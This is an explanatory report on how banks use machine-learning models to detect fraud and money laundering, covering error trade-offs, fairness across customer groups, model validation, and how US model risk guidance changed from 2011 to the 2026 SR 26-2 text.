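# Machine learning for fraud and money-laundering checks: what bank supervisors encourage and what AI rules restrict

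## How banks use machine learning to catch fraud and money laundering, and who regulates it

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past examples and uses them to judge new cases. Banks and payment firms use it to detect fraud and money laundering. Fraud is theft from a customer or the bank, for instance with a stolen card or a false identity. Money laundering is moving criminal proceeds through ordinary accounts to hide where they came from. The two often overlap because fraudsters need accounts to receive the stolen money. Investigators call the holders of these accounts money mules.

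It is in a bank's own interest to stop fraud, while anti-money laundering (AML) law requires it to know its customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicious activity. Banks that fail to do this can face large fines. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023) gives many examples, including the Australian bank Westpac, which agreed to a fine of A$1.3 billion after it failed to report almost 20 million international transfers properly. Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks and can order changes, have mostly encouraged banks to try machine learning against both fraud and money laundering. But an innocent person can lose a payment or a bank account if a model scores them wrongly, so rules on faulty models, AI and personal data also apply.

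### Two tasks

A bank's software has very little time to score a payment for fraud before the money moves, and the score decides whether the payment goes through. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested several fraud models on payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Conventional models, built from many small decision trees, returned a score in under a tenth of a second. Large language models took about a second or more, so the researchers would use them only for doubtful payments.

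Customer complaints, or the lack of them, show the bank some weeks later whether it was right to let a payment through. When a customer complains about an unfamiliar payment, the bank reverses it (a chargeback), and the next version of the model learns from it as an example of fraud. If the bank blocks a payment, nobody can be sure it was fraudulent. Tan and colleagues therefore had to estimate their wrongful blocks from payments that scored just under the blocking threshold and went ahead.

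Banks monitor for money laundering after transactions take place, as the Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* explains. Software raises alerts, and human analysts investigate them. This work has almost no need for real-time detection, according to *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026), which cites a 60-day window for filing a report.

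Banks seldom learn whether a customer they suspected was actually laundering money. If an analyst cannot explain a customer's behaviour, the bank files a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities that records a suspicion but does not prove a crime. Even when a case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely hears of it promptly, if at all, according to *AMLgentex* (2025), a study built on simulated laundering data. An anti-money-laundering model is therefore mostly trained on what analysts found suspicious in the past. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that there is no gold standard for labelling this data. A bank can use internal escalations, filed reports or closed accounts as labels, and a more serious step is not necessarily a more accurate label.

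### Rules and learned scores

The older method is a fixed rule, such as the Dutch association's example of an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. Such a rule is easy to understand, and an analyst knows at once why it triggered an alert. But it checks only one thing at a time, so a launderer who knows the threshold can avoid it by depositing €9,000 twice. It also flags customers who have legitimate reasons to deposit large amounts of cash every week, such as car dealers and church treasurers. Estimates of the share of rule-based alerts that are false run from as high as 95% to more than 98%, though these are industry impressions more than measurements.

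A machine-learning model can combine many weak signals into one score. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules. The model uses about 280 measurements of each customer, including the ratio of money in to money out over the last 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, the number of accounts held and the customer's age. Training adjusts a large set of decision trees until their combined output separates known mules from other customers. The model then gives each customer a score between 0 and 1, and the bank has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alert.

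Where a bank sets its alert threshold depends on staffing as much as on crime. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and its analysts can investigate about 100. The bank set the threshold at 0.8. A lower one would have found more money mules but flagged more cases than the analysts could handle.

Banks can also keep their existing rules for raising alerts and add a machine-learning model that closes the alerts it scores as very likely innocent, without an analyst opening them. The Dutch association calls this noise reduction and says that staff check random samples of the closed alerts. The risk is that the model closes an alert about a customer who is in fact suspicious.

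### From a score to a consequence

Suppose a customer who usually pays small local bills sends €3,000 to a new payee abroad one night. The fraud model gives the payment a high score, so the bank blocks it. The customer notices at once, calls the bank, and may be able to prove the payment is genuine.

Suppose the same account has been receiving money from several strangers and passing it on within the day. This time the AML system raises the alert, and the customer notices nothing. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) sets out three options for the analyst: accept an innocent explanation, keep watching, or open a case that may end in a report. If the bank files a report, the law generally forbids it to tell the customer. The bank may also restrict or close the account, and it may say very little about why.

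Analysts face much less risk for closing an honest customer's account than for leaving a launderer's account open. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?*, says investigators prefer to err on the safe side because nobody wants to be responsible for an account that later turns up in a laundering case. Individuals can also be penalized personally. In 2020, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, fined Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank, $450,000, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* (2024).

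Banks also use fraud models to screen applications for new accounts. In the account-opening data behind *Turning the Tables* (2022), the bank rejects flagged applications, so the applicant gets neither the account nor the credit card that comes with it.

### A worked example

Because fraud is rare, a model that wrongly flags a small percentage of honest payments can still raise more false alarms than it catches frauds. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the frauds (800) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments (4,995). The bank then retunes the model to catch 70% of the frauds (700) and wrongly flag 0.2% of the honest payments (1,998).

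| | First setting | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 700 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 300 |
| Honest payments flagged (false positives) | 4,995 | 1,998 |
| All alerts | 5,795 | 2,698 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 14% | about 26% |

If *p* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *t* the share of frauds caught and *f* the share of honest payments flagged, the share of alerts that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is one in a thousand, even a small *f* can produce more false alerts than true ones. Overall accuracy, the share of payments classified correctly, is not a useful measure here because a system that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

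The retuning spares 2,997 honest payers a blocked payment and reduces the staff's work. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single cheque-fraud alert at the Royal Bank of Canada can take up to twenty minutes. At that rate, the bank in the example saves about 1,000 hours. The 100 extra frauds harm either the victims or the bank, depending on who has to bear the loss. Leaving staff time aside, the change is worthwhile if a missed fraud does less harm than about thirty wrongly blocked payments. Statistics can't settle how those harms compare. A bank that must refund victims will weigh them differently from one that need not, and either bank could leave the customer's embarrassment at the till out of its calculation.

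Real banks accept far higher error rates when they screen new customers. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) draws on more than 500,000 online applications to a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent, and uses 5% as the usual limit on the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged. At that limit, a bank screening 500,000 applications could refuse 24,750 honest people. Even if the model caught all 5,000 fraudsters, they would make up fewer than one in five of the people refused.

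### What machine learning adds

A better model can reduce both missed cases and false alerts, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. The best recent evidence from live use comes from the bank OCBC. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 2,176 customer records, labelled using police seizure orders and analysts' past findings, and added unlabelled customers whom they presumed innocent. They tested it on data from later weeks than the training data, then ran it for a month in the bank's anti-money-laundering operation alongside three full-time analysts. Analysts confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as money mules, up from 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Confirmed mules therefore rose from roughly 129 to 269 a month, and false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

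This is a large gain, but it comes from comparing two systems at one bank, without randomly assigning customers between them. The paper also gives the analysts' load as 100 cases a week for four weeks, which is inconsistent with 302 alerts a month, so the percentages are more reliable than the counts. The paper measures success by the analysts' own verdicts, which they reached after seeing a language model's summary of why the system suspected the customer. In tests, such summaries sometimes overstated a factor's weight tenfold. The 89% figure does not account for mules who never became alerts. The model caught about 82% of mules in a test on past cases, but that test included only cases that somebody had already reviewed.

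Researchers can measure how many illicit accounts a system misses by testing it on simulated data, where every illicit account is known. The BIS Innovation Hub, part of the Bank for International Settlements, did this with the Bank of England in Project Hertha. Its June 2025 report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, describes a simulation of 1.8 million accounts, 308 million payments and 2,000 laundering schemes, with 1% of accounts illicit. Every model had to flag the same number of accounts. Banks using machine learning on their own customers found 44% of the illicit accounts, and 49% when they also received risk scores from the payment system that connects them. Models trained on the payment system's data with confirmed past cases found 39%, while models that only looked for unusual activity found 6%. The results show how much detection depends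 on confirmed cases, which real anti-money-laundering departments mostly lack. Hertha did not test fixed rules, so the results do not show how much machine learning improves on them.

A higher hit rate can also hide a drop in the number of laundering transactions caught. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared a simple rule with a learned model on simulated mobile-money payments. The rule raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 of 1,697 laundering transactions. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, and missed more than 96% of the laundering transactions. A lower alert threshold would have narrowed the difference but raised more false alerts.

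### Unequal errors

An overall false-positive rate can hide differences between groups of customers. Suppose a tenth of the honest payments at the invented bank come from recent migrants, whose transfers abroad look unusual, and the model wrongly flags 1.4% of their payments and 0.4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but recent migrants' payments account for 28% of the false alerts.

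Researchers on account-opening fraud therefore compare false-positive rates between groups, a test known as predictive equality. The test suits cases where a flag penalizes the applicant, because it shows whether an honest person's chance of refusal depends on their group. *FairGBM* (2022) applies it to age, using data from a large European bank.

For money laundering, *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a customer's country alone affects a model's classification. The team, from the Swiss institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, used 5,078,345 simulated transactions between 515,088 accounts, with 5,177 transactions labelled "suspicious". They added each account's country and a measure of its activity, then changed the country in the model's input and counted how often the classification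 changed. They also split the total effect of country into two parts. The first comes from differences in how people in different countries pay, which the team regards as potentially acceptable. The second is the direct effect of country on customers who behave alike, which they call unfair. The models whose accuracy gained most from the added information tended to show larger fairness violations.

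The countries in that study are artificial, guessed from bank names and currencies, so it cannot show that any real bank mistreats any real nationality. But it does illustrate how that could happen. Under AML guidance, banks should treat foreign links and new accounts as signs of risk, and a foreign student has both. The OCBC model instead flagged older customers more often, and age was its most influential input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mule recruiters may find older people easier targets. That may be true, but they report no false-positive rates by age, which would show whether the model wrongly flags honest older customers more often.

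Complaints about discrimination in bank checks predate machine-learned scores and can arise without them. In July 2024 the Dutch human rights monitor found that ING had discriminated against two clients by ordering extra checks because of their foreign surnames, in one case over a transfer of €100 (DutchNews.nl, 2025). In a letter to its customers, ING (2025) acknowledged that the discrimination they experienced was mostly linked to ethnic background or nationality and mostly arose in legally required checks, such as those against money laundering. A model trained on the results of such checks can reproduce the same discrimination. Banks have difficulty testing for this because they need to know which group each customer belongs to, and European data-protection law forbids processing data on ethnicity, with narrow exceptions.

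### What validation consists of

Validation means having people who can challenge a model's developers check that the model works as intended and that its limits are known. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on model risk, which is the chance of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The guidance divides validation into three parts that apply well beyond the United States.

The validators first examine the model's design, asking whether each input has a reason to be there and whether the training data resemble the customers the model will score. At OCBC they might ask why age matters so much, or how the model is affected by labelled data in which 77% of customers were mules, a share no real bank has (the developers reduced it to one in six). Next they compare the scores with outcomes that were not used in training. If the model gives a hundred customers a score of 0.9,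 about ninety should turn out to be mules. Above OCBC's threshold, the scores differed from the actual share of mules by about two percentage points on average.

Banks monitor a model for as long as they use it, because criminals change their methods. In the Coinbase data, periodic retraining raised a conventional model's precision, the share of its alerts that were right, by 4.2 percentage points over a version that was not retrained. But when a coordinated attack produced 206 of the 235 frauds in a single week, the retrained model missed much of it because it had last been retrained before the attack.

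The second and third parts are weaker in AML. A bank can work out its precision from the alerts it has investigated. Recall, the share of all wrongdoing that the model catches, requires a count of what the model missed, and launderers have no reason to report that to the bank. Banks usually try to estimate it by investigating a sample of customers who scored below the threshold. The Dutch association warns that these samples are small and that the reviews are often quicker than a normal investigation. If analysts checked 300 of 100,000 unflagged customers and found nothing suspicious, the result would still be statistically compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 1,000 undetected launderers.

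Fraud teams have the opposite problem of not knowing when they have blocked an honest payment, but they can test this by letting a few doubtful payments through. An AML team would have to justify deliberately leaving suspicious customers alone.

### The authorities

Bank supervisors judge whether a bank's controls work and whether it manages its models properly. US supervisors include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state bodies such as New York's Department of Financial Services. Financial-intelligence units receive suspicious activity reports, analyse them and pass the serious ones to the police. The American unit, FinCEN, can also fine banks. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets the anti-money-laundering standards that underlie the work of both supervisors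 and financial-intelligence units. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them.

Data-protection authorities oversee the same systems to protect customers. They enforce rules on fairness, access to one's own data and automated decisions, which are decisions that have real effects on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. AI authorities, the newest regulators, enforce laws such as the EU AI Act, which sets duties for a list of high-risk systems and makes an exception for fraud detection. Equality bodies like the Dutch monitor can also intervene.

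Supervisors find the launderers a bank missed, while data-protection authorities hear from the customers it wrongly shut out, and banks have to guess how the authorities will weigh these two errors. In 2024 the New York City Bar Association attributed smaller institutions' reluctance to invest in machine learning to cost and to uncertainty about how much credit supervisors and law enforcement would give them for it. The nine cases that follow, from the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Singapore, raise the same three questions. When one authority encourages these systems but a rule treats them, or similar systems, as risky, what is a bank expected to do, how thoroughly does anyone check the model, and who is accountable to the customers the bank wrongly blocks or refuses?

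## US model risk guidance and money-laundering models, 2011 to 2026

Since 2011 American banks have checked their models against the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. Its examples come mostly from lending, trading and capital planning, but its definition of a model also brought in money-laundering software. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into "quantitative estimates". Software that reads a month of transactions and scores each customer fits that definition. A list of fixed rules is harder to classify, since a rule that flags every cash deposit above a certain sum does not estimate anything. Many banks counted their rules as a model anyway, and many examiners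 expected them to.

The two agencies described model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused model outputs, such as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in it and can get it changed. Any of those conditions can fail in an AML department. A statistician who has never read a suspicious activity report may not understand the model's purpose. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has an incentive to approve the model. A junior analyst who finds a flaw may be unable to persuade the head of compliance to fix it.

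The agencies also warned that a model's users rarely dispute results that suit them. This is a serious problem in money-laundering checks, because a team with a backlog of alerts has little reason to question a new model that halves the backlog.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to validate a model before first use, with effort in proportion to the risk. If the validators found serious flaws, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until they were fixed. It was also supposed to review every model at least once a year and validate any material change. Supervisory guidance is not law. It sets out what a supervisor regards as good practice, and a bank may depart from it. The FDIC adopted the same text in 2017, after which all three federal bank supervisors used it.

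### The 2018 statement on innovation

In December 2018 the three supervisors, together with FinCEN and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), issued a Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing. They encouraged banks to try new methods, including artificial intelligence, and tried to ease worries that might deter them. For banks worried that a pilot would fail, the agencies promised that an unsuccessful pilot would not in itself bring supervisory criticism, which is an examiner's formal finding that a bank must fix something. They gave a weaker assurance to banks worried that a pilot would uncover years of laundering their old system had missed. Gaps that a pilot exposed would not necessarily lead to action, and the agencies would not automatically treat the old process as deficient if an AI system caught activity that process had missed.

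So a bank was safer running a pilot that found nothing than one that found a great deal. The promise also covered only the pilot, and the 2011 guidance applied as usual once a bank wanted to replace its old system with the new one.

According to the Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, the statement led some institutions to start exploring supervised machine learning for AML, meaning models that learn from cases people have already labelled.

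### The 2021 statement on AML models

Bankers kept asking how the 2011 guidance applied to anti-money-laundering work. They complained that it might discourage the industry from adopting new technology, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's alert *Federal Banking Regulators Update Guidance on Model Risk Management Practices* (2021). On 9 April 2021 the supervisors replied with the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), which they wrote in consultation with FinCEN and the NCUA.

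The supervisors left each bank to decide whether an AML system was a model. They gave examples of systems that probably were not, such as a simple tool that flags transactions on a single factor, like wire transfers above a set value, and software that adds up a customer's cash transactions for the reports banks must file on large cash movements. They also accepted that AML models differ from others because banks lack information about real outcomes, may need to change a model quickly when criminals change their methods, and usually put "coverage over efficiency". A bank could therefore produce more alerts to miss fewer launderers, and make smaller changes without validating the whole model again.

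That loosened the guidance, but the supervisors kept one expectation for all automated monitoring, including systems that banks called tools. They wrote that prudent risk management includes periodically reviewing the thresholds and having someone independent validate the system's methodology and effectiveness.

The legal basis for that expectation is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, and the rules under it, rather than the model guidance. They require every bank to run a compliance programme, which must include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training, according to the OCC's *Request for Information and Comment* (2021). Mondaq's legal commentary *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance* concluded that, although the guidance was not binding, a regulator "could easily determine" that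 unvalidated monitoring fell short of the law.

The agencies published the request for information alongside the statement and took comments until 11 June 2021. They asked, among other things, whether model risk management had delayed better AML systems.

### Does validation slow better tools down?

Two trade associations replied in detail, and their letters contain most of the public evidence for delay. Some members of the Bank Policy Institute reported that examiners had told them to apply the 2011 guidance "to the letter" to AML and sanctions tools. Banks that counted most such tools as models and validated all of them before launch had "substantial delays" in responding to new laundering methods. Testing, writing the documents, and teaching the validators about AML all took time. Banks also found it hard to switch off a rule that almost never led to a report, because they might then miss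 a launderer. In sanctions screening, some banks spent heavily on documenting whether their software would recognize names that no real payment would contain, such as "N0Rth K0Re@".

Rowe and Strand (2021), writing for the American Bankers Association, added cases from both large and small banks. Examiners expected one bank to validate each of the roughly 60 rules in its monitoring system. Examiners often wanted banks to run a new system alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer. Several bankers had postponed or abandoned changes because they were unsure whether the changes were material. Some boards of directors had concluded that the cost of satisfying the guidance outweighed the likely improvement.

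The Bank Policy Institute also argued that much of the standard validation method does not suit AML models. Banks get too little feedback on their reports to compare a model's output with real outcomes. Benchmarking compares a model with another source, but reports are confidential, so a bank cannot check its filing decisions against those of its competitors. If a bank builds a second monitoring tool for comparison, it gets a second set of alerts and has to guess which tool is "more right".

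These are good arguments, but the evidence for the delays is thin. Neither letter gives the number of banks affected or the length of the delays, and both associations wanted more freedom for their members. Rowe and Strand also report that one regional bank had no delays because its validators could review new rules quickly enough. This suggests that staffing problems at some banks are as much to blame as the guidance. The model risk managers they consulted thought the guidance worked well and cautioned against changing it. No banker could give an example of a problem found by the extra layers of review, but the bankers answering were often the people under review, and banks rarely learn about launderers they missed.

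Most of the complaints were also about fixed rules. The Bank Policy Institute said its letter described the tools most banks were using at the time, and it conceded that the 2011 guidance fits better where complex statistics decide which customers trigger alerts. Rowe and Strand called AML models "deterministic systems", which is true of fixed rules but a poor description of models trained on past cases. They said full validation adds cost and delay to machine learning too, but their detailed examples are mostly about rules, lists and thresholds. The letters make a strong case against treating a cash-deposit rule like a trading model, but a weaker case for exempting a machine-learning model from that treatment.

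The complaint about long parallel runs matters most for machine learning. Rowe and Strand suggested that banks should test new systems on historical data instead. But historical data contain verdicts only on customers whom the old system flagged. If the new model flags other people, the bank cannot tell whether they are launderers or honest customers until someone investigates. A parallel run forces the bank to investigate them, but it need not last a year. OCBC compared its mule model with its old rules after one month of live use, and a large American bank would have more alerts to judge from.

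A later study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests that uncertainty about the rules may make a bank hesitate to use a model even when nobody has told it to do more validation. GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed regulators, industry groups, technology firms and four deposit-taking institutions. Representatives of financial institutions said they were more cautious about AI where a task needed high reliability or explainability, or where they did not know how the rules would apply. The sample is small, and GAO warns against generalizing from it.

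In the same report, regulators told GAO that if nobody can explain a model's output, a bank may not be able to judge whether the design is sound, and independent reviewers and auditors may not be able to do their work. GAO urged the NCUA, whose model risk guidance was narrow, to cover more kinds of models in more detail, and the NCUA generally agreed. Eleven months later, the three bank supervisors narrowed their own model risk guidance.

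### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the supervisors withdrew the 2011 guidance and the 2021 statement. They replaced them with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which has twelve pages, compared with about twenty in the 2011 text. The OCC sent the same guidance to its banks in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and rescinded the booklet its examiners had used for model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls the new approach more principles-based. The agencies replaced many uses of "should" with descriptions of what "sound practice" involves.

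The new guidance contains nothing specific to money laundering, so the 2021 concessions on missing outcomes and on favoring coverage over efficiency have lapsed. A bank can still defend the same choices under the general principle that validation should suit the model. The 2021 sentence on independently validating every monitoring system has also lapsed. Reese Orman, writing in the trade magazine Bank Director, interprets the change as treating AML monitoring, alert scoring and customer risk ratings like other highly material models, such as credit models.

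The agencies expect the revised guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank may still need it if it relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC tells the banks it supervises that the guidance generally does not apply to those with $30 billion or less unless they have significant exposure to model risk. The OCC tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, within the limits in the text. The 2011 guidance had no asset threshold, and the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), extended it to every banking organization the Federal Reserve supervised, adjusted for size and complexity.

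Model risk is now defined as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models". The 2011 definition did not include the word "financial", and its examples included damage to the bank's reputation. The change follows the Federal Reserve Board's decision in June 2025 to remove reputational risk from its bank examinations, which is recorded in a notice on the Federal Reserve's copy of the 2021 statement.

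The added word "financial" matters for AML because a fine for missing a launderer is a financial consequence, while wrongly closing an honest customer's account loses the bank only a little income and perhaps some staff time spent answering complaints. Under the 2011 wording, a newspaper investigation into wrongly closed accounts would have counted as a model risk even if the bank lost no money. Under the 2026 wording, a bank can leave it out, though the introduction also mentions flawed "risk management decisions", and a conscientious bank could include wrongful closures under that heading.

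A bank now ranks its models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, measured for instance by the size of the portfolio it affects. An anti-money-laundering (AML) model might score low on exposure because no loan book depends on it. The Bank Policy Institute argued in 2021 that an error in an AML tool was much less likely to hurt a bank's finances than an error in its capital calculations. But the law requires banks to monitor transactions, and the Federal Reserve and its partners say that models for meeting regulatory requirements or managing financial risk generally carry more risk than others. An AML model's purpose therefore raises its ranking. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to list the model and watch whether it becomes more important.

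Validation still generally comes before first use, but a bank may now use a model sooner when circumstances demand it. The agencies give the example of "an urgent business need". The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limits, tell the relevant people about them, and consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely. The 2011 guidance allowed early use only when validation was not feasible, for lack of data or similar reasons. The Bank Policy Institute had asked for room to launch a tool as a pilot and validate it later, and the change meets much of that request. A new laundering method spreading through a bank's accounts would clearly be urgent, but the agencies have not said who decides what is urgent or how long validation may wait.

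Under the 2011 guidance, validators were supposed to check a model's theory and compare it with alternatives, with support from published research and industry practice. That suits a model in which an economist chose each variable for a reason, but a set of several hundred decision trees has no theory of this kind because training sets the splits. The 2026 guidance says that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than assessing the theory.

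Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to a score. For a suspected money mule, they might show that the ratio of money in to money out raised the score a lot and the customer's age raised it a little. This helps a validator spot inputs that the model should not use, but the estimates can be wrong, and they do not show whether the customer is a mule. Benchmarking has the weakness that the Bank Policy Institute described, but a bank that replaces fixed rules with a learned model can use those rules as the benchmark and have analysts investigate the customers on whom the two systems disagree.

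The agencies kept "effective challenge", with much the same conditions as before, but they now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organizes its risk staff. Stout's consultancy paper *Modernizing AML Transaction Monitoring Model Risk Management* reads this as permission for validators to be organizationally closer to developers, provided the bank can show that it reviewed the model rigorously and managed conflicts of interest. In a small team, that could mean faster work by people who know AML, but it also makes it easier for a friendly colleague to sign off on a model.

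### What "no supervisory criticism" is worth

The guidance's most noticed sentence says that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote still allows supervisory action for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's own letter reflects this limit by saying that non-compliance *alone* will not bring criticism. An examiner who finds an unvalidated AML model therefore cannot rely on the guidance alone and must show that the bank's controls are inadequate under the Bank Secrecy Act rules or that the practice endangers the bank.

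The promise was not entirely new. The footnote refers to rules on the role of guidance that the agencies adopted in 2021, and the 2021 statement had already said that the model guidance lacked the force of law. If the banks' letters are right, examiners still treated it as binding. Whether the 2026 text changes this therefore depends more on examiners' habits than on its wording.

Advisers to banks expect examiners to stay interested. Orman predicts that regulators will likely recommend validation as sound practice if a bank skips validating a minor model without documenting why. Stout expects examiners to want a reasoned record of how the bank classified its AML systems. Both warnings are plausible, though consultancies make money from this kind of documentation.

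### Rules outside, machine learning inside, agents outside

The 2026 guidance's narrower definition of a model may matter more to AML departments than anything described above. It now covers only complex quantitative methods, and excludes simple arithmetic and "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A system that raises an alert whenever a customer deposits more than $9,000 in cash three times in a week is therefore not a model under the guidance, but a machine-learning model that replaced it and scored the same customers would be covered.

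The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, systems that produce text or take actions by themselves. In a footnote, the agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. Suppose a bank wants software to close the alerts that look innocent. The guidance covers a conventional classifier trained on past investigations, but not a language-model agent that reads the customer's file, writes a short explanation and closes the alert, even though the agent does the same work and its mistakes may be harder to predict. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must now sort out agentic AI by themselves. The agencies were still planning a request for information on the subject in July 2026, according to CRA's *MRM Guidance SR 26-2 In the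 Era of AI* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for treating rules and learned models differently. An examiner can read a rule and see what it will do, while a learned model can fail in ways nobody notices until they test it. The banks' letters showed that heavy validation of rules produced a lot of paperwork and few known discoveries. But simple rules can also do harm. A crude rule can miss launderers for years and flag thousands of innocent customers, such as church treasurers, and excluding rules from the guidance gives the bank less reason to look for either problem.

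The boundary between deterministic rules and models is unclear because many banks use statistics to set the thresholds of their rules. Rowe and Strand describe a process in which analysts investigate cases just below a threshold and model risk staff then use statistical methods to adjust it. One could defensibly call such a rule "deterministic" or say that it has a statistical theory behind its design. Stout says that basic rule thresholds "may no longer qualify" as models, and notes that some monitoring products now use AI to recommend thresholds. A bank could use machine learning to design its rules, run only the finished rules on live transactions, and argue that it has no model in production.

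An invented example illustrates the effect on a bank's choices. Suppose that in 2022 a large bank spent 100 working days a year validating its fixed rules, and would have spent 160 on a machine-learning replacement that was better at detecting money laundering. Switching would have added 60 days. In 2026 the bank takes the rules off its list of models and spends 30 days on the AML testing that the law still requires. Lighter expectations also cut the work on the machine-learning model to 130 days. Both options now take less work to check, but switching adds 100 days instead of 60.

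How much this deters a bank depends on how many false alerts the new model would eliminate. A hundred working days is about 800 hours. If an analyst spends twenty minutes on each alert, a model that produces 2,400 fewer false alerts a year saves that much time in its first year, and 2,400 is not many for a large bank. The work of validation alone should therefore not stop a large bank with a good model, but the delay might, and so might the fear that an examiner will ask about every customer whom the old rules flagged and the new model does not.

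Banks in different positions have different reasons to act:

- A large bank that mainly wants to avoid trouble can keep its rules and enjoy the lighter paperwork. The consulting firm KPMG tells banks that the new definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", meaning that they can strike many systems off their lists of models.
- A large bank with too many alerts has good reason to add machine learning on top of its rules, and it will need a full validation file for the addition.
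- A bank below $30 billion will probably buy whatever its software vendor offers. Rowe and Strand describe community banks as largely captive to such products, and even before 2026 vendors were often reluctant to reveal how they worked. If the bank's exposure to model risk is small, the guidance now does little to help it insist. Its AML duties remain, and the bank answers for the vendor's mistakes.
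- A bank that wants to move fast has a reason to prefer a language-model agent to a conventional classifier, since the guidance covers only the classifier. But a cautious bank may draw the opposite conclusion. No published standard exists for the agent, so the bank has nothing to point to when an examiner asks whether its checks were good enough, and GAO's interviews suggest that banks hold back in just this situation.

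FinCEN, which has doubts of its own about model risk guidance in AML, looks at the same choice from the side of catching criminals.

### One model, two validation files

A hypothetical bank with $80 billion in assets has built a model from several hundred decision trees that scores customers for signs of being money mules. It wants to use the scores to raise alerts.

In 2022 a large US bank would have validated a money-laundering model in the way that Rowe and Strand report as typical. Validators examined the model's purpose, theory, implementation, performance, monitoring and governance. They repeated this every one to three years, depending on the risk, and reviewed performance annually. For money-laundering models they took extra care over the input data, the design and whether the system had been set up correctly. According to the Bank Policy Institute, staff confirm that every relevant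 transaction reaches the system, check the data on its way from the bank's other software, sample customers who triggered no alert, and count how many alerts end in a suspicious activity report.

In 2026 most of that work remains sensible, and the bank would be unwise to drop it. The main differences are these:

| Part of the file | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a model? | Yes, on the broad definition | Yes, as a complex statistical method |
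| How important is it? | The bank judges by its effect on business decisions and compliance | The bank judges by exposure and purpose, and the legal duty to monitor raises the ranking |
| Is the design sound? | The bank defends its method and inputs against alternatives, research and industry practice | The bank may rely more on interpretability measures or a comparison with the old rules |
| Does it work? | The bank tests alerts and a sample of unflagged customers, and can cite the 2021 statement on missing outcomes | The bank runs similar tests and justifies any gaps itself |
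| When may it start? | After validation, unless validation is not feasible | After validation, unless a need is urgent and the bank adds controls |
| When does the bank look again? | At least once a year | As often as the model, its changes and its importance warrant |
| What about the old rules? | Often a full file of their own | Possibly no model file, but AML testing continues |
| What if the file is poor? | The guidance is not binding, but examiners often act as if it were | An examiner needs an unsafe practice or a breach of law |

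A bank that started using this model in an emergency in 2026 could have a shorter model file for the first months, with a cap on alerts and a weekly review in place of finished tests. By the end of the first year, the two files could look similar. The largest practical change is to the old rules, which may no longer need a model file at all.

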